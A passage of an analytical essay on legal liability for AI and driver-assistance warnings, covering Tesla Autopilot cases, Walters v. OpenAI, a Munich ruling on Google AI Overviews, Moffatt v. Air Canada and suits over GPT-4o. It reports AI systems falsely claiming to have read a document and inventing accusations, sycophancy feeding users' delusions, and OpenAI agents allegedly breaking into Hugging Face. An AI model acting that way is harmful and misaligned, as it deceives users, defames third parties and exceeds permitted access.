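The objection to complete immunity is even stronger. If publishing a fault freed a developer from responsibility for it, the easiest response to any bad test result would be to publish it without fixing the fault. American cigarette manufacturers gained limited protection of this kind after Congress prescribed their warning label.

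Anthropic's record suggests that developers can still be somewhat candid under the threat of penalties. It published its August report when SB 53 was already in force, about ten weeks before it filed to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and gains more from frankness than most of its rivals would. Scores on the transparency index range from 14 to 95, which suggests that developers' attitudes to disclosure differ a good deal.

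A court can also separate compensation from punishment. If a developer knew that its chatbot was unreliable about blood pressure drugs and did nothing except disclose this in its system card, the man's two nights in hospital cost him as much as if the developer had kept quiet. He could recover that loss in either case, and the court could reserve any punitive damages for developers that hid what they knew.

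## Tesla Autopilot: a deployed system that relied on warnings

AI companies publish little about what happens once people are using their models. American regulators, however, have required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems since 2021, so the record for Tesla's Autopilot is unusually detailed. Tesla sold Autopilot with a warning about a known limitation. The car could steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver had to watch the road the whole time.

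### What Autopilot did and what Tesla told drivers

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classifies the combination as Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, meaning it assists a driver who remains in charge.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that drivers must keep their attention on the road and their hands on the wheel at all times, and intervene when necessary. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions. The owner's manual warned that the system might not work properly on other roads, or in rain, snow or ice.

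The car also warned people as they drove. It checked for the driver's hands mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, and used visual alerts and chimes if it detected none. Drivers who kept letting go were locked out of Autopilot. These warnings are much better than the notice below a chat window, because they appear when the user stops complying and repeatedly ignoring them has consequences.

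Tesla could also have used the car's location to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, a technique called geofencing. It could have monitored attention with a camera facing the driver, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at his lap. Both technologies were on sale by 2019, though few cars had them.

### What the crash investigators found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation on 13 August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It was examining 16 such crashes by June 2022, when it upgraded the investigation.

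NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary by its Office of Defects Investigation, describes detailed data from 11 of the crashes. All the drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during that final use of Autopilot.

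So most of these drivers had passed the car's attention check, which measured the wrong thing, and had not been ignoring chimes. They did disregard the general instruction to watch the road, but a louder chime would not have helped drivers whose cars never sounded one.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

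| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | None recorded |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident, usually while cruise control stayed on | 111 | None recorded |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver would have had to react in 109 of the frontal collisions. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about 145 metres. In 19 of those 59, it was visible for ten seconds or more.

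The accidental switch-offs suggest a different design problem. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then turned itself off. The systems NHTSA tested from other makers let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla warned drivers to stay involved in the driving, but NHTSA thought Autosteer's design could discourage them from doing so.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that did so much of the driving. It also said that driver misuse does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly when the misuse is foreseeable. Product liability law is similar where it requires a reasonable, safer design.

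### A recall that mostly added warnings

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. It said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update.

Depending on the car's hardware, the update made visual alerts more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to turn on and off. It added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. It also suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The suspension counts as mitigation because it stops inattentive drivers from using Autosteer whether or not they heed an alert. Most of the other changes still depended on the driver's response, and Tesla did not confine Autosteer to the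 highways it was meant for.

On the day NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another into whether the recall remedy was adequate. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) for the second investigation cites 20 crashes after the update and worrying results from preliminary tests. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who trust Autopilot too much are probably the least likely to opt in to extra supervision.

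By January 2026, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counted 2,007,492 updated vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled. It is still unclear whether the update worked. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion more than two and a half years after opening the second inquiry.

### Why the crash counts can't settle it

The apparent fall of almost three quarters in monthly crashes after the recall is close to meaningless. NHTSA identified 216 crashes of the three kinds in the table in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month, and 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. But cars received the update gradually, and NHTSA's early list of later crashes was probably incomplete.

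Even complete counts would not be enough, because the effect of the alerts depends on a rate:

crash rate = crashes with Autopilot on ÷ miles driven with Autopilot on

The second quantity is exposure, the number of miles driven on Autopilot. Suppose drivers had 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and then the new alerts annoyed them, so they used Autopilot for only 60 million miles and had 75 crashes. The number of crashes would fall by a quarter, but the rate would rise from 1 to 1.25 per million miles. The remaining miles might also be on harder roads or with less careful drivers, so a fair comparison would have to adjust for both.

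The number of crashes is uncertain too. For the most part, Tesla's cars automatically report only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla can miss even a severe crash if there is no mobile signal or the impact breaks the antenna. Most other makers rely on customers to report crashes, so comparing the companies' raw totals would be unfair to Tesla. NHTSA says it did not rely on such a comparison and also examined whether an attentive driver could have avoided each crash.

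That method provides good evidence that the warnings left a serious and avoidable risk. It can't show how many crashes the warnings prevented, because no one reports a crash that a chime helped a driver avoid. It also can't show whether driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla could have learned much more by sending the update to a random half of its cars first and comparing crashes per mile.

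### Two California juries sided with Tesla

Tesla successfully used its warnings as a legal defence in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury cleared the company after a Model S swerved into a kerb and injured its driver. Tesla had argued that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. Jurors said afterwards that they believed Tesla had warned drivers and that distraction was to blame, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management.

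The second case, in Riverside County, is weaker evidence about warnings. Micah Lee died when his Model 3 left a highway at 65 mph and hit a palm tree. Tesla said that he had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on. The jury decided by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect, meaning that it did not depart from its intended design, but was not asked whether that design encouraged misuse.

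A federal jury in Miami found against Tesla less than two years after the Riverside verdict. After Riverside, an industry analyst had told Reuters that Tesla's disclaimers were a powerful defence and that anyone would struggle to beat the company in court.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it, went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

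In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's total came to

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025).

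In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said it had warned him repeatedly, but he "neither read nor followed" the warnings. He drove that road every week, knew about the stop sign and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions.

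Tesla's strongest point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so controlling the speed himself. Drivers also searched for dropped phones long before Autopilot existed. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot had made him willing to look away. McGee testified that he "trusted the technology too much" and expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

They said that Tesla should have included three features:

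- **Geofencing.** Autopilot would not have been available on that road, so McGee would have known that he had to steer. Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing. It added that the Cadillac was a hands-free car and therefore not comparable.
- **A camera facing the driver.** It might have detected McGee looking down. Tesla's own check could not, because he had a hand on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. Four cars had such cameras at the time.
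- **Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.** This is the plaintiffs' weakest proposal. Tesla said no car could do it in 2019, and that attempting it would make cars brake for hazards that weren't there.

Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product, and a feature may have been possible even if few companies offered it. Tesla conceded that some additional features might have been "feasible" but denied that the law required them. It also argued that any claim that geofencing or a camera would have changed McGee's behaviour was speculation. That objection is fair, since nobody can rerun the drive, but the same uncertainty applies to Tesla's claim that he would have crashed anyway.

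The car had previously locked McGee out of Autopilot for taking his hands off the wheel. Tesla considered this irrelevant because he was holding the wheel when he crashed. But a company's claim that it shifted responsibility to a user is weaker when its own system has recorded him ignoring its instructions. McGee also failed to read the warnings, which suggests that better wording would not have prevented the crash. That helps Tesla against the claim of failure to warn, but it also makes a safer design more important.

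### A name that contradicted the warning

The plaintiffs also blamed the name "Autopilot", saying that other makers chose terms such as "driver assist" so that people would not rely on the technology too much. NHTSA had made a similar criticism, writing that the name suggests "drivers not being in control". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that the system might be better than a human driver.

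A buyer would have heard the name Autopilot and Tesla's boasts about it before reading any manual. After months of uneventful commuting, he could easily take the instruction to keep his hands on the wheel for a legal formality. However, McGee acknowledged that he was responsible for controlling the car, and a Tesla engineer testified in the Riverside case that he did not think drivers believed their cars were autonomous. The trials did not separate the effect of the name from the effect of watching the car steer itself competently every day, and the second effect may well have been larger.

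According to the law firm WSHB, the judge in the Miami case dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because Tesla owed the plaintiffs no direct duty of the kind that claim requires. But she let the jury consider the marketing, together with the design and the warnings, when it decided whether Tesla had consciously disregarded a known danger, the question on which the $200 million depended.

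A driver's family may be better placed to sue over marketing. In February 2023, Genesis Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine in California at about 70 mph. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, the judge dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla then settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided that claim. Warning labels likewise did not protect cigarette manufacturers from claims that they had lied.

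An AI developer runs the same risk if it advertises a chatbot as an expert and prints "can make mistakes" underneath.

### The bystanders and the appeal

Like the builder whom a chatbot accused of fraud, Benavides and Angulo received no warning. Tesla's warnings could protect them only by changing McGee's behavior.

The outcome would probably have been different if the victim had been the driver. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla, even if the jury had found the same defects. The verdict therefore does not show that warnings no longer work as a defence against claims by people who received them.

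Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of all three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive award would be about $128 million.

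Punitive damages may be the more vulnerable part of the judgment. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had barred them in a lawsuit over another fatal Tesla crash from 2019 (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Tesla says the evidence in the two cases is materially identical.

Business groups have also backed Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that companies need not warn of obvious dangers such as distracted driving, and that large verdicts will discourage them from introducing features that save lives. The concern about verdicts is serious if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. Determining that would require reliable crash rates per mile on comparable roads, which Tesla is better placed than anyone to produce.

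The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the court accepts that McGee was solely to blame, Tesla will owe the plaintiffs nothing, and they will have only what he paid them.

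## What courts and regulators have made of AI disclaimers

In the Autopilot trials, juries weighed a carmaker's warnings after someone had died or been injured. A few courts have now decided how much legal weight such warnings carry when an AI system's false statement harms someone's reputation or finances. The decisions so far come from lower courts and a small-claims tribunal, so other judges need not follow them.

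### A false accusation in Georgia

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of a gun-rights news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, a gun-rights group. He first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and pasted in only a link.

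ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read the document. Riehl pasted the link again. This time it said it had reviewed the document, and described a suit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. On his next attempt, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. ChatGPT then produced the full text of a nonexistent complaint, with a case number from an unrelated case.

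OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists several warnings Riehl had received: a notice at sign-up or login, a clause in the terms of use, and a line below the text box stating that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had also given him invented answers before. He searched the web for the accusation, found nothing, and phoned the head of the foundation, who told him it was made up. According to the ABA Journal, he established that the accusation was false within about an hour and a half, and he never published the story. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

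OpenAI and Walters disagreed about what Riehl had believed in the meantime. OpenAI quoted his testimony that parts of the output were "nonsensical". In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) quoted other passages, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he did not believe the message about having no internet access, because ChatGPT then convincingly stated that it did have access. Those statements gave him a reason to discount the warning, much as the name "Autopilot" did for drivers.

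### Three grounds for OpenAI's win

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Walters failed to show any of the three things he needed to: that a reader could reasonably take the false statement as fact, that OpenAI was at least negligent, and that he was entitled to damages. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes the three grounds as independent, so any one of them would have been enough for OpenAI to win.

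On the meaning of the statement, Cason held that nobody who knew what Riehl knew could reasonably have taken the output as "actual facts" about Walters. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives her reasons. OpenAI had published several disclaimers, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. Riehl also admitted that he knew the output was false, based on his knowledge of the lawsuit and his own research. The disclaimers clearly mattered here, but Riehl also had the real document and sat on the board of the organisation it concerned, and few users have those advantages in spotting a false output.

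On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. In a passage quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, she found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care. She based this finding on both the company's "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucinations and its "robust and recurrent warnings", so she did not have to decide whether the warnings alone would have been enough.

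Cason also ruled that Walters was a public figure on gun rights. American constitutional law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or probably false. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the output before Riehl saw it.

Walters admitted under oath that the story had not harmed him. He also never asked OpenAI for a correction, and Georgia law requires such a request before a court can award punitive damages for defamation.

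| Ground | Main reason | Part played by the disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| Not a statement of fact | A reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as one | Large, together with Riehl's own knowledge and ChatGPT's messages about its limits |
| No fault | Walters had no evidence that OpenAI fell below a reasonable standard | Partial: one of two reasons for finding that OpenAI took care |
| No damages | Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm | Almost none |

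OpenAI would therefore have won on damages even without a disclaimer. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the case so weak that it offers only limited insight into when developers might be liable.

### How a stronger claim might fare

The builder whom a chatbot accused of fraud would have a much better claim. He is not a public figure, so he would have to prove only negligence. He also has damages, because the homeowner believed the story and hired someone else. Since the homeowner believed it, OpenAI's defence on the first ground would rest almost entirely on the notice.

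That ground has some merit. A false accusation damages a reputation only if someone takes it seriously, so a warning that makes readers doubt it protects the person accused. But the legal test is what a reasonable reader would believe. If a court decided that no reasonable reader trusts a chatbot that carries a notice, the builder could lose his case because of a sentence he never saw, even though it did not stop the homeowner from believing the false claim. Spearing and colleagues found that ChatGPT's notice made no detectable difference to how far a misleading article persuaded its readers. A judge can reply that people ought to read more carefully than they do, but the builder's reputation would still be damaged.

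According to *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), Cason also cited expert evidence that Riehl had contributed to the false output by how he prompted ChatGPT and by his "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings about its limitations". That may be a fair criticism of Riehl, but it is harder to see why it should reduce what OpenAI owed to Walters, who was not in the conversation.

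In his brief, Walters compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a gossip chooses which rumours to pass on and nobody at OpenAI chose this one. Still, most people would think the gossip's disclaimer excuses very little. Walters also cited a Georgia decision under which the label "fiction" doesn't protect a passage that readers could reasonably take as fact.

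The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the ruling. Its *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them. This is a fair reading of the second ground, where Cason counted both the warnings and the work to reduce errors in OpenAI's favour. The first ground gives developers much less reason to reduce errors, because if a disclaimer means that no answer counts as a statement of fact, a more accurate model adds nothing to the defence. Eric Goldman's blog makes a similar point, that if disclaimers alone can defeat such claims, bringing them is pointless. It also notes a weakness in the second ground, which is that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court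 will judge it.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's search engine now shows some users an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, alongside the usual links. In January 2026, when anyone typed the name of a certain Munich publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche*, or "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the shop had a reputation for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps, and often changed its name to avoid being traced. It also wrongly linked the publisher to other companies. One of its cited sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

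On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the overview as Google's own statement. German law is lenient towards ordinary search results because a search engine only points to what other people have written and can't check the whole internet. The judges thought the overview was different because the AI had summarised its material in its own words, arranged it under its own headings and added advice on what customers should do. It had also made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges reasoned that if Google were not answerable for those claims, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked sites had never made them.

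At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users can follow the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges assumed this was true for the sake of argument, but held that someone who makes a false statement generally remains liable for it even if readers could have disproved it with more research. German courts take the same approach to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and had to check all the links, the overviews would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for them.

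People use an AI summary to avoid reading ten web pages. A developer that defends itself by saying everyone knows to read those pages anyway comes close to denying that its product does what people want it for.

However, the ruling did not test a warning like the one Riehl saw. The judges noted that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. Further explanations were behind a three-dot icon. Google could have answered that point with a clear notice beside the text, but it would still have faced the principle that a chance to check does not remove liability.

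Google also had a chance to correct the mistake. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges considered whether a duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, but they did not need to decide, because Google had received a complaint and still had not compared the overview with its sources. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court issued the order anyway, because Google had not made a binding promise and the AI might produce the old text again.

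The ruling was preliminary and may not last. Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reported in June that Google intended to appeal, and quoted a spokesperson saying the company invests heavily in the quality of its overviews. No decision on an appeal appears to have been published since.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, describes the falsehood in the Munich case as ordinary but the theory of liability as far from ordinary. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin judges thought that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. Grünecker prefers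 this view and warns that the Munich approach could lead companies to block too much. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, since whether a summary counts as advertising is a different question from whether a company must stop repeating a damaging falsehood.

### A wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada did not refund the money, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

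In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information (Rivers, 2024). The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which Rivers, who decided the case, called "a remarkable submission". It also argued that the right information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another.

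Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer with one click, but this didn't matter because nothing had given Moffatt a reason to check. A notice that the chatbot could be wrong might have provided one, and Air Canada could then have argued that relying on the answer was unreasonable. The decision mentions no such notice. Air Canada cited its contract terms but failed to produce them, so Rivers could not assess them.

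### Why the three cases came out differently

The cases differ in many ways besides country, so their outcomes are only weak evidence that American courts accept AI disclaimers while German and Canadian courts reject them.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Munich ruling on Google | Moffatt v. Air Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | Defamation | Violation of a company's personality rights | Negligent misrepresentation |
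| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who complained | The person the answer was about | The companies the answer was about | The customer who relied on the answer |
| Warning about errors | Several, which the reader had seen | None in the overview itself | None mentioned |
| Did anyone believe the answer? | The court found that Riehl did not | The court did not examine individual readers | Yes |
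| Did the firm know of the error before the claim? | No | Yes | Yes, but only after the flights |
| Result | OpenAI won | Google must stop, but pays no damages | Air Canada had to pay |

The difference in remedies alone explains much of the difference in outcomes. An order to stop saying something false costs a careful company less than damages do, so it is easier to justify without proof of fault. The burden of proof also differed, since Walters had to produce evidence against OpenAI, while Google had to support the truth of several of the damaging claims and could not.

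The Munich judges gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion at issue was generated by an algorithm and did not reflect anyone's convictions. Free speech mattered much more in Georgia, where the rule on public figures protects publishers who make honest mistakes.

Air Canada's position was different because its chatbot was describing the airline's own refund policy, which customers naturally expect an airline to know, while ChatGPT has no special authority on lawsuits in Washington State. Air Canada was also using the chatbot to serve customers, and the tribunal heard nothing about who had built it.

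Those differences aside, Cason and the Munich judges still disagreed about how users treat AI answers. Cason thought that a user who knows about hallucinations doesn't take an unverified answer as fact. The Munich judges thought that people do take a complete and confident answer at face value, and that a company offering such answers must accept this. The experiments on AI advice better support the Munich view of how people behave. In one, by Kim and colleagues, people's final answers usually agreed with the AI even when it was wrong.

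None of this settles the case of the man with the blood pressure tablets. Like Moffatt, he was a user who relied on an answer, but like Riehl, he had seen a notice. Because his injury was physical, he could also claim that the chatbot was defectively designed, which none of the three claimants argued. Under the Restatement's rule, a warning would not excuse the developer if a reasonable redesign could have prevented much of the risk.

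### Warnings as evidence of what a company knew

A company that warns of a danger can hardly deny knowing about it. Walters tried to use this against OpenAI. He said it was hard to imagine a defendant showing more awareness that it was spreading falsehoods, and he quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth.

The argument failed because nobody at OpenAI knew that this answer was wrong, although the company knew that some of its chatbot's answers were. To prove actual malice, AEI explains, Walters had to show that OpenAI was aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false.

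That protection probably doesn't extend far beyond defamation. In a claim for negligence or a defective product, the injured person usually has to show only that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm. If a developer had recorded that its chatbot often got one class of blood pressure drug wrong, it could not defend itself by saying it had never seen the specific answer that put a man in hospital.

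Governments are now suing OpenAI over the difference between what it allegedly knew and what it told the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names several OpenAI companies and Altman personally. It relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and describes ChatGPT as a public nuisance. Florida alleges that the defendants knew ChatGPT was dangerous but promoted it as safe and reliable. It also alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors addicted.

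Much of the case concerns advertising. The Florida Attorney General describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and social media posts that present it as a way for people to manage their health care. The state alleges that none of these disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong. The complaint also contrasts Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" with an international study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. That study covered several companies' chatbots and only asked about the news, so it is a poor guide to the quality of ChatGPT's farming advice.

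These allegations have not been tested at trial. OpenAI might answer the part about accuracy as it did in Georgia, where it said that it had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, that nobody can feasibly check a chatbot's answers as it writes them, and that it had warned users repeatedly. It can add that anyone who opened ChatGPT after seeing the farm advertisement would have found a notice below the text box. Deception claims generally depend on whether a reasonable consumer would be misled, and one court has already ruled that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed an invented answer.

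That ruling may be less useful to OpenAI here. American consumer law usually judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, and a correction in small print elsewhere doesn't necessarily cure a misleading one. If the advertisements did persuade people to trust ChatGPT with their farms and their health, OpenAI will also find it harder to argue that no reasonable person believes ChatGPT's answers.

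A disclosure can shift responsibility, if at all, only for the risk it describes. The accuracy notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes," does not address the most serious allegations, because it does not warn parents that a chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. The private suits over OpenAI's model GPT-4o raise the same problem.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and California followed in November. They too allege that the company knew of dangers while assuring the public that its products were safe. California also alleges that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot". A jury could take that phrase as a sign that the company takes the danger seriously, or as an admission that the danger was already serious.

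In the same month, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen went further and asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Such warnings are good evidence that the leaders consider the technology dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a particular model is defective or has inadequate safeguards. Many of those leaders also gave the warnings while asking governments to regulate the whole industry. If the suit succeeded mainly because of these statements, executives elsewhere would learn not to voice such fears.

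A developer's legal risks depend on how specific a disclosure is and who sees it. A vague notice proves little about what the company knew, but it also tells users little. A specific warning beside the relevant answer is strong evidence that the company knew of the risk, but it also gives the company a respectable defence against a user who ignored it. If the same finding appears only on page 140 of a system card, an injured user's lawyer can still quote it, and the company can't plausibly say that it warned the user.

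### What court records leave out

Most disputes never produce a judgment. Moffatt pursued a few hundred dollars for more than a year, which few people would do. The builder may never find out why the homeowner chose somebody else. Companies also settle, often on confidential terms, as Tesla did with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez. Since a company can settle the claims it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, published rulings may well make its defences look stronger than they are. OpenAI's case, for example, was easier to defend because the claimant admitted that he had lost nothing.

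A legal victory also doesn't show that a company did what it morally owed. OpenAI could have won on damages even if it had made no effort to prevent hallucinations and had warned nobody. Nor does losing show that a company was to blame if the claimant didn't need to prove fault. In the Munich case, even a very careful company could have received the same order.

Cason's finding that OpenAI took reasonable care comes closest to a moral judgement, but she heard an expert from only one side. When Riehl first gave ChatGPT the link, it correctly replied that it could not open the document. If it had given the same reply when he pasted the link again, it would not have accused Walters of anything, however careless Riehl was about the warnings. Walters presented no evidence on how difficult it would have been in 2023 to make the model give that answer consistently, so the judge had no reason to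 consider that question.

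## GPT-4o: a disclosed risk and the harms later alleged

Unlike the claimants in those three cases, families and former users suing in California allege that a chatbot's design physically harmed people. They say GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024, made vulnerable people dependent on it, fed their delusions and, in some cases, contributed to their suicides. In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a possible risk eight months before the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the first of these suits.

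| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI adds GPT-4o to ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI publishes the system card |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| 24 to 29 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdraws it |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam's parents sue |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of distress |
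| November 2025 | Seven more suits follow, and OpenAI answers the Raines |
| February 2026 | A court coordinates 12 suits, and OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2024

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has six short paragraphs on emotional reliance and "anthropomorphization", which means attributing human traits to nonhuman things. OpenAI thought GPT-4o's realistic voice might encourage this. It had noticed early testers using language that might indicate a bond with the model, and gave one example: "This is our last day together." It did not report how many testers spoke like this or try to measure their attachment.

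OpenAI wrote that these remarks seemed benign, but that it needed to investigate how such effects might develop over longer periods. People might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. A model that completed tasks and remembered personal details could also create "over-reliance and dependence".

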